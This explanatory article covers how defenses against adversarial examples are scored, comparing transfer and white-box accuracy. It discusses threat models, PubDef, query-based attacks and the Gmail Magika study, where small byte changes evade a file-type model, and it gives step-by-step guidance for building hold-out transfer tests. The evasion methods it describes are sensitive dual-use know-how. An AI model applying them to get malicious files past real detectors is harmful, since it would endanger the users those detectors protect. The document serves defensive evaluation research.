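# Scoring adversarial defenses: worst-case accuracy under hold-out transfer attacks and white-box accuracy

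## What the two robustness scores measure

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A defense is anything a developer adds to a model, or changes in its training, to make such inputs harder to find. Researchers score defenses in two main ways. In a transfer attack, they make adversarial examples on other models, called surrogates, and submit them unchanged to the defended model, called the target. In a white-box attack, they search for examples with full knowledge of the target, including its weights and the defense. Each score is the target's accuracy, the share of inputs it still gets right, and the two scores can differ widely for the same model.

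Most of the methods come from work on image classifiers. An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, has color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. With three color values per pixel, each image is 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. ImageNet, the other common test set, has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. In the figures collected in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the best undefended model reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

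### The perturbation budget

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for whatever raised the network's error most. To make "hardly perceptible" testable, researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε. The usual budget, called an ℓ∞ limit, allows each color value to change by at most ε.

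Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so budgets are given in 255ths. The standard budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, which lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to eight of the 255 steps. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defenses, uses that budget for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Papers on transfer attacks often allow 16/255. A score means little without its budget, and scores measured under different budgets aren't comparable.

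The perturbation budget has to be small enough that the correct label doesn't change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a solid gray square, so no classifier can beat guessing. They also concede that a cap on pixel changes doesn't match real threats well, since a real attacker might rotate the image instead. But they argue that the cap is worth keeping because it is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

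In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) begin their explanation of why such small changes do so much damage with the simplest classifier, one that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, an attacker who moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the total by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m, as much as moving 96 of the 3,072 values across their full range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

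Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for this attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the model's error, then moves every value by ε in that direction in a single step. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time.

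### Why examples transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues also found that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. Transfer attacks rely on this effect, which researchers have explained in several ways.

Goodfellow and colleagues think adversarial examples transfer between models because the models learn similar functions. If a perturbation's direction matters, and not the exact point it reaches, two networks with roughly the same weights will share many adversarial examples. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, using adversarial examples made on a deep network. When a simple linear classifier also got one of these examples wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a strongly nonlinear classifier. They did not think linearity explained every shared mistake.

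Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features" in the data. These are patterns that predict an image's class well but that people do not notice and a tiny perturbation can reverse. To show that these features exist, the researchers perturbed CIFAR-10 training images until a standard network classified each as a randomly chosen class, then relabeled the images with those classes. The new labels look wrong to a person. A network trained only on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing gives 10%, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. The researchers also trained five network designs on a similar set made with a ResNet-50 network. The designs that learned most from it were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial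 examples fooled most often.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) offer a newer explanation of why attacks transfer in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, based on how networks store what they learn. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and changing one disturbs others. Models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. In small artificial networks, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as these overlaps converged, though the setting was built to control the overlap.

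On all of these accounts, transfer depends on the pair of models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) notes that an attack on the input always transfers between two networks that compute exactly the same function, but transfer between real pairs is much less reliable. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made examples on ResNet-50 with a basic multi-step attack at a budget of 16/255. The examples fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, VGG-16 (an older network of the same general type) 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. The transformer had no defense, yet its accuracy in this test was 92.5%. A better attack from the same surrogate fooled it 46.3% of the time. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) similarly concludes, from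 tests on detectors of faked images, that a low success rate may reflect a badly matched surrogate rather than a robust target.

### Adversarial training and ensembles

Adversarial training is the defense behind most of the examples in this field. At each step the developer attacks the current version of the model and trains it on the resulting examples with their correct labels. Formally, the aim is to find the weights θ that minimize the worst loss (the training measure of error) within the budget:

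$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

In practice, adversarial training uses an attack to approximate the inner maximum, so a weak attack can produce a weak defense. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training on handwritten digits to cut the error rate on white-box examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted it among the few approaches that nobody had defeated. However, it lowers clean accuracy. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compiled average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% under attack. Adversarially trained models also make good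 surrogates, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes to a weakness they share because they rely on the same meaningful regions of an image.

A model ensemble is a group of networks whose outputs the developer combines into one answer, hoping that the errors of individual networks will cancel out. Plain ensembles give little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on handwritten digits from different random starting points. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples aimed at the whole group and 87.9% of those aimed at just one member, as one would expect if the members share most of their adversarial examples. Attackers also use ensembles, making examples that fool several surrogate models at once. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues train a single model on adversarial examples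 generated using several others.

### True robust accuracy, and why both scores can only overestimate it

Both scores stand in for a quantity that is usually impossible to compute. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that no perturbation within the budget can make the target misclassify:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

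Here x is an image, y is its correct class, and f(x+δ) is the target's prediction after the attacker adds the perturbation δ. The term in braces is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image scores 0 if any allowed perturbation succeeds. 𝔼 then averages these scores over inputs. The attacker may also leave the image unchanged (δ = 0), so true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

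Random trials are unlikely to find the minimum when failures are rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker looks for it on purpose. Checking every allowed version of an image is also infeasible, because a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 has 3,072 values with up to 17 possible settings each, or up to about 10^3,780 versions. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient general method is known.

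So every test tries a small selection. Write S_i for the perturbations that a test tries on image i. On n test images the measured score is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in S_i} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\}$$

The minimum over part of a set cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole set. So if every perturbation in S_i respects the budget, the measured score on those images is at least as high as the true one. This applies both to transfer tests, where S_i holds examples made on surrogates, and to white-box tests, where it holds the examples found by searching on the target. It also applies under any of the usual worst-case rules for combining several attacks.

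If 50 of 100 test images have at least one perturbation within the budget that fools the target, true robust accuracy on the 100 images is 50%. A white-box attack that finds a fooling perturbation for 35 of those 50 gives a score of 65%, and a transfer attack that succeeds on 20 gives 80%. Neither attack can give a score below 50%, because the other 50 images have no fooling perturbation within the budget.

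Such overestimates are common. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but two, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, because the original tests had missed perturbations that AutoAttack found. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

The one qualification is that the test images are only a sample of the inputs the target might receive, so an unlucky sample can make a measured score lower than the true score on all inputs. With 1,000 images and a score near 50%, this sampling error is about three points either way, and with 10,000 images it is about one.

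Certification methods prove, for particular images, that no allowed perturbation can change the model's answer. The share of images with both a correct answer and such a proof is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. By contrast, *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) points out that accuracy under a fixed set of attacks guarantees nothing about any other attack. But certified accuracy is often far below a model's true robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues warn, so most comparisons of defenses rely on attacks.

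### No fixed order between the two scores

A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, because someone who holds the target's weights can also make examples on a surrogate. If each attacker uses the best attack available to them, white-box accuracy therefore cannot be higher than transfer accuracy. But the measured scores depend on which attacks the evaluators ran. In the example of the 100 images, the transfer attack's 20 successes need not be among the white-box attack's 35, and the transfer attack could have had more successes than the white-box attack.

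Tramèr and colleagues observed both orders in one experiment. They tested two versions of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 10,000 images at a budget of 16/256. Each transfer figure below is the lowest accuracy over 20 attacks, made on three hold-out surrogates (models that played no part in training the defense) and an ensemble of the three. The accuracies in the table are converted from their error rates.

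| Version of Inception v3 | Clean | Transfer | White-box, single step | White-box, random step first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 78.0% | 48.8% | 30.4% | 20.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 78.0% | 59.2% | 73.4% | 35.2% |

For the undefended model, the white-box scores are lower than the transfer scores, as expected. For the adversarially trained model, accuracy under the single-step white-box attack is 73.4%, about 14 points above the transfer score. Training against the same kind of attack had left the model with misleading gradients close to each image, a problem called gradient masking. When Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before computing the gradient, white-box accuracy fell to 35.2%, which means the model's true robust accuracy on those images had always been no higher than that.

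Transfer accuracy estimates how well a target holds up against attackers who cannot see inside it and have to work from other models. White-box accuracy is meant to get as close as possible to true robust accuracy by giving the attacker full knowledge of the target.

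## Deciding which attacker the score should represent

Which of the two scores a developer should rely on depends on who might attack the model, what they know and what they can do.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model states which attackers a defense should stop. Carlini and colleagues build it from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker's goal is the mistake they want the model to make. Some attackers gain from any wrong answer, but someone sending malware needs the detector to classify a malicious file as harmless. Capabilities include the changes the attacker can make to an input, which for an image are limited by a perturbation budget. For a deployed model, they also include how many inputs the attacker can submit and what the system returns. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the weights, the network's design, the training data and the defense,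 and it largely determines which of the two scores is appropriate.

Suppose a photo-sharing site filters banned images. In its threat model, the site might assume that an attacker wants a banned image to pass and can change each color value by up to 8/255. The attacker knows how the site trained its filter and can collect similar images, but doesn't have the weights and can upload only ten images before the site closes the account. The site should then measure transfer accuracy, using surrogates trained the same way as its filter. If it moves the filter onto users' phones, where an attacker can copy the weights, it should measure white-box accuracy instead.

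Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because without one nobody can prove a claim of robustness wrong. The developer could dismiss any successful attack by saying the defense was never designed to stop it.

Labels such as "white-box" and "gray-box" are not precise enough to serve as a threat model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses from four leading security conferences. Some papers gave their "white-box" attacker the training data and others didn't, and one paper's "gray-box" attacker knew as much as another's "white-box" attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that researchers drop these labels and state what the attacker knows about each part of the system.

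### The case for white-box scoring

Under Kerckhoffs' principle (1883), a cryptographic system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to defenses against adversarial examples. They think it unreasonable to assume that a defense method will stay secret, and see no justification for testing against attackers who don't know that the defense exists. A defense that withstands attackers with full knowledge will also withstand weaker ones.

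They do allow a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the one received.

Model weights are a weak secret by these standards, as a case at Google shows. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify each attachment's type and route it to the right malware scanner. Google had released Magika as open-source software, and Gmail ran the same weights. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues could therefore run a white-box attack on a production system, with Gmail's permission (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, 2025). In seven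 common file formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files, and the files still worked. The researchers also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, though they had to remove its file extension and pick a sample that popular antivirus scanners missed.

They then tested how much secrecy would help. If Gmail ran a retrained copy of Magika with private weights, attacks made on a single surrogate would succeed 35% of the time with 10 bytes changed, compared with about 90% for a white-box attack. But attackers who trained more surrogates came close to the white-box rate. Hiding which bytes of the file the model reads also gave little protection. A large enough set of surrogates raised the success rate above 90%, and the secret failed the extraction test because attackers could narrow down the hidden positions by sending test files.

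The defense that worked uses a secret key. One round of AES, a standard cipher, scrambles a file's bytes with the key before the model reads them. Nasr and colleagues attacked this version with 512 surrogates trained under other keys, and they report that a well-resourced attacker needs to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. Google deployed the defense and can replace the key if it leaks, though it would have to retrain the model. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access could still succeed.

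Attackers can also recover unpublished weights. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue for transfer scoring in *PUBDEF*, but they concede that attackers can reverse-engineer a model once it ships to users. They cite work on Google's phishing filter and Tesla's Autopilot. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2021 study of mobile apps, which found that 41% of those using machine learning did nothing to protect their models.

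White-box scoring also makes sense when there is no attacker. The maker of a self-driving car may want to know how badly the car's vision system can fail under unlucky conditions, and keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent such failures. Carlini and colleagues argue that if attackers with full knowledge try hard to cause a failure and can't, this is strong evidence that one won't happen by chance either.

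### The case for transfer scoring

Supporters of transfer scoring reply that most attackers don't have the weights. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, call white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems because companies guard their weights closely. An attacker without the weights can try to learn from the target's answers, but companies can limit how many inputs a user sends. A transfer attack avoids both obstacles, since the attacker builds it on other models and may need to submit only one input to the target.

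Defending against white-box attackers also lowers clean accuracy, so every user gets a less accurate model even if no one attacks it. When Nasr and colleagues adversarially trained Magika against 10-byte changes, its clean accuracy fell from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. They dropped the idea, partly because even a small loss affects millions of Gmail users.

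Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that developers should use ordinary security measures to block white-box and query attacks, and train the model against those that remain. Their PubDef is the most complete example of a defense designed around the transfer score.

### PubDef

PubDef's threat model covers transfer attacks from public models. The attacker has every public model for the same task, including its weights, but can't train or fine-tune a model. The attacker can submit one or more adversarial inputs but can't search for one by querying the target repeatedly. Sitawarin and colleagues are thinking of systems such as login checks and malware detection, where a single failed attempt may get the attacker caught.

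This leaves the attacker with a finite list of choices, each pairing one public model with one attack algorithm. Sitawarin and colleagues first treated the problem as a game with four public models and one algorithm. If a defender trained four separate models, one against each attack, and chose among them at random with the best possible odds, the defender would average 73.0% accuracy. A single model trained against all four attacks reached 90.4% to 96.3%, depending on the attack.

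PubDef is therefore a single model, trained on clean images together with adversarial examples made in advance on a few public models. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the most important difference between public models was how their developers had trained them, so they took one model from each of four groups:

- models with ordinary training
- models adversarially trained under an ℓ∞ limit
- models adversarially trained under an ℓ2 limit, which caps the overall size of the change
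- models trained to cope with corrupted images

The experiments on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet left out the ℓ2 group because such models were hard to find. All the training examples came from PGD, a standard multi-step attack. Since PubDef can reuse these examples, 50 epochs of training take about half as long as white-box adversarial training.

The test of PubDef used 24 public models for each dataset, half of them ordinary and half robust. Running 11 attack algorithms on each model gave 264 attacks per dataset. The transfer accuracies below are for the single attack that lowered accuracy the most (a per-attack worst case). The adversarially trained models are the best on RobustBench with the same architecture as PubDef.

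| Defense | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 transfer | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 transfer | ImageNet clean | ImageNet transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The paper also gives the ImageNet result as 62.3%, and as 62% in its abstract. The 62.3% figure comes from training on all the attacks equally, while 63.0% comes from giving more weight during training to the attacks that cause the most error.

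PubDef was trained against only three or four of the 264 attacks used to test it. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% under the worst attack from training and 88.6% under the worst attack that combined a new surrogate with a new algorithm. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 52.6% to 50.8%. The drop was larger on ImageNet, from 70.6% to 68.6% when only the surrogate was new and to 63.0% when the algorithm was new. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations are more alike than researchers had assumed. Perturbations made on adversarially trained models pointed in fairly similar directions, but those made on ordinary models didn't, so similarity explains only part of the result.

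However, the "unseen" models helped to tune the defense, so strictly speaking they aren't hold-out surrogates. While choosing what to train on, Sitawarin and colleagues measured accuracy against attacks from every public model, and swapped in another model from the same group if it did much more damage. They made one swap for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. A public model released later might do more damage.

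PubDef's transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the choice of training models. Without the corruption-trained model, it fell from 88.6% to 56.9%. Choosing one model at random from each group gave 77.3% on average. When the random choice could miss a group, the average was 62.9%, lower than the accuracy of adversarial training.

A white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues expected this and say that the defense suits only models whose weights stay secret. They add that it covers only ℓ∞ perturbations and that a determined attacker could probably get around it by collecting data and training a private surrogate.

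The private surrogate is the most serious gap, because the threat model assumes attackers don't have one. In the Gmail study, training extra surrogates brought attackers close to white-box success. An attacker who knows the defense can also copy it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks transfer between models with the same type of defense, even under small budgets. None of the 24 surrogates in the PubDef test was a PubDef model, so the 88.6% doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who trains one.

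### Query-based attacks

Query-based attacks fall between transfer and white-box attacks. The attacker doesn't have the weights but can submit an input, look at the model's output, adjust the input and try again. Some attacks need the model's score for each class, while others need only the predicted class. In both cases the attacker learns about the target model itself, which a pure transfer attacker never does.

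A model can do well against transfer attacks and badly against query-based attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the Square attack, which uses the model's output scores, on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries per image. They then repeated the test with an existing defense against query-based attacks that adds random noise, here with a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Model | Clean | 1,000 queries | Clean, with noise | 1,000 queries, with noise |
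|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.2% | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 67.3% | 85.0% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 8.8% | 88.9% | 79.8% |

With the noise, PubDef is about as robust as the adversarially trained model, but its lead in clean accuracy shrinks from 10.8 points to 3.9. PubDef keeps the full 10.8-point lead only where something other than the noise stops the queries.

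Companies have other ways to stop attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defenses, which first block automated activity, then check the account and its behavior, and only then use a model to examine the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds the attacks less effective against real cloud services. Another defense records past queries and rejects new ones that look too similar. Early results were good, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) disputes that these systems are safe.

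The number of queries is also a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which entrants altered phishing pages to get past seven detectors. The winning team of two used only 320 queries but took 42 days. Someone working alone got the same perfect score in 12 days with 608 queries. A threat model that limits queries should therefore also specify how much time and expertise the attacker has.

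### Whether hiding the defense helps

Secrecy may still help a defender, even though Kerckhoffs' principle is that defenders shouldn't count on it. Fenaux and colleagues tried to measure what a defender loses by disclosing only that the model has a defense. They ran nine transfer attacks across 181 models and found that attackers generally did better when the surrogate and target were either both defended or both undefended.

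They turned the results into two games. In the first, a Nash game, attacker and defender choose between defended and undefended models without seeing each other's choice. In the second, a Stackelberg game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. The cost of transparency is the difference between the target's error rates in the two games. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the target's error rates were:

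| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender must announce a choice, the best one is a defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the choice stays hidden, the defender can do slightly better by using an undefended model with some probability q, set so that the attacker gains nothing by preferring either surrogate:

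$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

This gives q ≈ 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%, so disclosure raises the defender's error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, disclosure raised the error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and left it unchanged in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the strongest attack, the increase was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

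Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. The effect is real but small, and it doesn't contradict Kerckhoffs' principle. At q = 21.5%, the attacker does equally well with either surrogate, so the defender could publish the odds without losing anything, as long as the outcome of each random draw stayed secret. The loss comes from having to commit to one model in advance. Carlini and colleagues allow this combination of a public method and a secret random draw.

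### What real attackers do

There is little evidence that criminals use either kind of attack. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then looked at a commercial system that detects phishing pages from screenshots. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples.

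The phishers used simple tricks on those pages. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. None of this requires a gradient, although Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how the phishers made the pages. Their sample also included only pages on which the detector had low confidence, so it excluded any adversarial example that the detector misclassified with high confidence.

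Later work adds little to this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detection systems because outsiders can neither see nor query the model. But its claim that there are no real cases relies on earlier work by Apruzzese. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics with no malicious purpose carried out some of the supposedly real-world attacks, which leaves it unclear who else would want to. Researchers also carried out the Gmail attack, but it had an obvious criminal use, and the open weights made it fairly easy.

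This evidence, often cited against white-box scoring, counts almost as much against transfer scoring, because a transfer attacker normally computes gradients too, only on a different model. If real attackers just blur logos, neither score represents them, and the developer should test against blurred logos. The better argument for transfer scoring is that attackers who use gradients often won't have the defended model's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues think it is appropriate for researchers to assume attackers with perfect knowledge, but they also see high practical value in defenses against attackers who know less.

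### From deployment facts to a score

The choice of attacker depends mainly on whether attackers can get the target model's weights, whether they can train a similar model, and how many of the target's answers they can collect.

| Facts about the deployment | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The weights are public, or the model runs on users' devices | White-box accuracy |
| There is no attacker, and the developer wants to know the worst case | White-box accuracy |
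| The weights are secret, and attackers have only public models and a few attempts | Transfer accuracy with public models as surrogates |
| The weights are secret, but attackers can collect data and train models | Transfer accuracy that includes surrogates trained with the same defense |
| The weights are secret, but attackers can send many inputs and see the answers | Transfer accuracy, and accuracy under query-based attacks |
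| The defense depends on a secret key | Transfer accuracy with surrogates trained under other keys, and whether queries reveal the key |

A company that relies on secret weights should measure white-box accuracy as well, because it shows how much protection would remain after a leak.

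## Building a transfer test from hold-out models

An evaluator who wants to measure transfer accuracy works in this order:

1. Choose the test images.
2. Choose the surrogates.
3. Remove any surrogate that helped to train or tune the defense.
4. Choose the attacks and the loss that each one tries to raise.
5. Fix the perturbation budget and the number of steps.
6. Make the examples and check that they fool the surrogate they came from.
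7. Submit them unchanged to the target and record its answer for each image.

Tramèr and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of test in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, where they scored their defense on attacks crafted on three models not used in its training. Their rule for choosing surrogates has held up better than their choice of attacks.

### Test images

Tramèr and colleagues drew 10,000 images at random from the ImageNet test set, so their error rates include mistakes that the target makes without any attack. Many papers on attacks select images differently. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) picked 1,000 images that all seven of their models classified correctly and reported a success rate, the share of those images that the target gets wrong after the attack.

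Robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified images on which the attack fails. If a target has 80% clean accuracy and an attack succeeds on 40% of the images the target classifies correctly, its robust accuracy is 80% × 0.6 = 48%, not the 60% found by subtracting the success rate from 100%. Picking images that several models get right also favors easy images, which are probably harder to attack. To compare the transfer score with a white-box score, an evaluator should use the same randomly chosen images for both.

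Models may also expect images of different sizes. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) made adversarial examples at 224 by 224 pixels and enlarged them to 299 by 299 for targets that needed it. Simple resizing averages neighboring values, so it can't push the perturbation above ε, but it can weaken it and make the target look a little safer than it is.

### Surrogates and the hold-out rule

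The surrogates used to compute the score must be hold-outs, meaning they played no part in training or tuning the defense. Training on examples from a surrogate gives the defense the correct labels for that surrogate's attacks, which is the same problem as having test images in a training set. The public models in the PubDef test weren't true hold-outs because they were used to tune the defense.

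The rule doesn't specify how different a hold-out has to be. Tramèr and colleagues had only four network designs for their tests on handwritten digits, so they retrained the surrogates from new random seeds before attacking with them, which changed the weights but not the designs. On ImageNet, one hold-out was a 101-layer ResNet v2, although two of the defended models had trained on examples from a 50-layer ResNet v2. A stricter test would add a surrogate from a family not used in training the defense, such as a vision transformer.

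"Hold-out" has a second meaning in this literature. Dong and colleagues use the term for the target model, because they attack a group of models that excludes the target.

An evaluator can choose among several kinds of surrogate, each representing a different attacker. An undefended baseline, which has the target's design and training data but not the defense, represents an attacker who knows the task but doesn't know about the defense or can't reproduce it. The evaluator should also submit the same adversarial examples to an undefended model as a second target. If that model classifies nearly as many correctly as the defended model does, the defense explains little of the defended model's accuracy on them.

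An independent copy is a model that the evaluator trains with the same defense, architecture and data as the target but from a different random seed. It represents an attacker who knows everything except the final weights. Tramèr and colleagues similarly define a black-box attacker as someone who knows the training procedure and architecture and can collect similar data, but doesn't know the target's weights or the random numbers used to train them. Without such a copy, the evaluator can't rule out that the defense works only because nobody has attacked anything like it before.

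In their ImageNet tests, Tramèr and colleagues always used surrogates with a different architecture from the target's. They say this made attacks on adversarially trained models stronger. They also report, without giving figures, that one of their defended models resisted adversarial examples made on another.

If the defense gives a model misleading gradients, however, a defended copy will have them too and will produce weak adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues found that Inception v4, an undefended target, misclassified 39.2% of single-step examples from an ordinary Inception v3 but only 31.1% of those from an adversarially trained one. A test should therefore use undefended surrogates as well as a defended copy.

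Public models represent an attacker who downloads whatever is available. They take little effort to use, but they usually share the target's training data. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* that researchers rarely test transfer between models with different training sets. If a company's training data is private, a surrogate trained on the same images gives the simulated attacker an advantage that a real attacker might not have. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes the alternative of training the surrogate on other data from the same distribution.

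The last option, for an attacker who has several models, is an ensemble of surrogates. An example that fools all of them is more likely to fool another model.

### Attacks, budget and steps

Every gradient attack is designed to raise a loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. For one of their attacks, Tramèr and colleagues used a margin loss, which compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the others. Other attacks are designed to change what a middle layer of the surrogate computes, since middle layers tend to be less specific to one model than the final output. Zhao and colleagues found that middle layers worked much better than the last one, but that an attack using only this kind of loss transferred worse than the basic attack.

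The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two defenses. Wang, Ge and colleagues used adversarial examples from the same ResNet-50 surrogate to test an adversarially trained model and HGD, a network that cleans up an image before it reaches the classifier.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | HGD, error | Adversarially trained model, error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-step | 5.9% | 39.7% |
| With momentum | 17.9% | 40.6% |
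| GRA, a newer gradient attack | 73.6% | 49.7% |

Anyone who ran only the plain attack would have picked the wrong defense for this threat.

Transfer tests normally use a perturbation budget of 16/255, with ten steps of 1.6/255 each, so an evaluator can't compare the results with RobustBench's ImageNet scores, which use a budget of 4/255.

Running an attack for longer doesn't necessarily make it stronger. Zhao and colleagues ran three momentum-type attacks for up to 100 steps, and all three reached their best transfer rates within about ten. Further steps didn't help and sometimes lowered the rates. They recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps instead of trusting a single setting.

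An attacker who can't query the target can't use it to choose these settings. Wu and colleagues suggest using a second surrogate instead. They generated examples on DenseNet-201 and tested them on VGG-19, and the setting that worked best there also worked best against a 154-layer network of another type. Tuning the attack on the real target will probably lower the score, but the score then represents an attacker with query access.

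The evaluator should next test the examples on the surrogate used to make them. When the surrogate was an ordinary model, the plain multi-step attack of Dong and colleagues succeeded on 98.6% to 100% of images. A much lower success rate suggests a bug or a surrogate with misleading gradients, unless the surrogate has an effective defense. The adversarially trained Inception v3 would have failed this check, because a single-step attack raised its error only from 22.0% to 26.6%.

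Passing the check shows only that an attack works on its own surrogate, not that it will transfer. Examples that fail on their surrogate should still be tested on the target, because they may fool it. If those images were dropped, the score would measure accuracy on only a selected subset.

### How attackers make examples transfer

The plain multi-step attack repeats one small move:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\varepsilon\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\big\}$$

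Here f is the surrogate, α is the step size, and Clip keeps every value within ε of the original image. Dong and colleagues found that as they raised the number of steps from one to ten, the examples fooled other models less often. They attribute this to small regions of error in each model that other models don't share. An attack that always follows the current gradient can easily end up in one.

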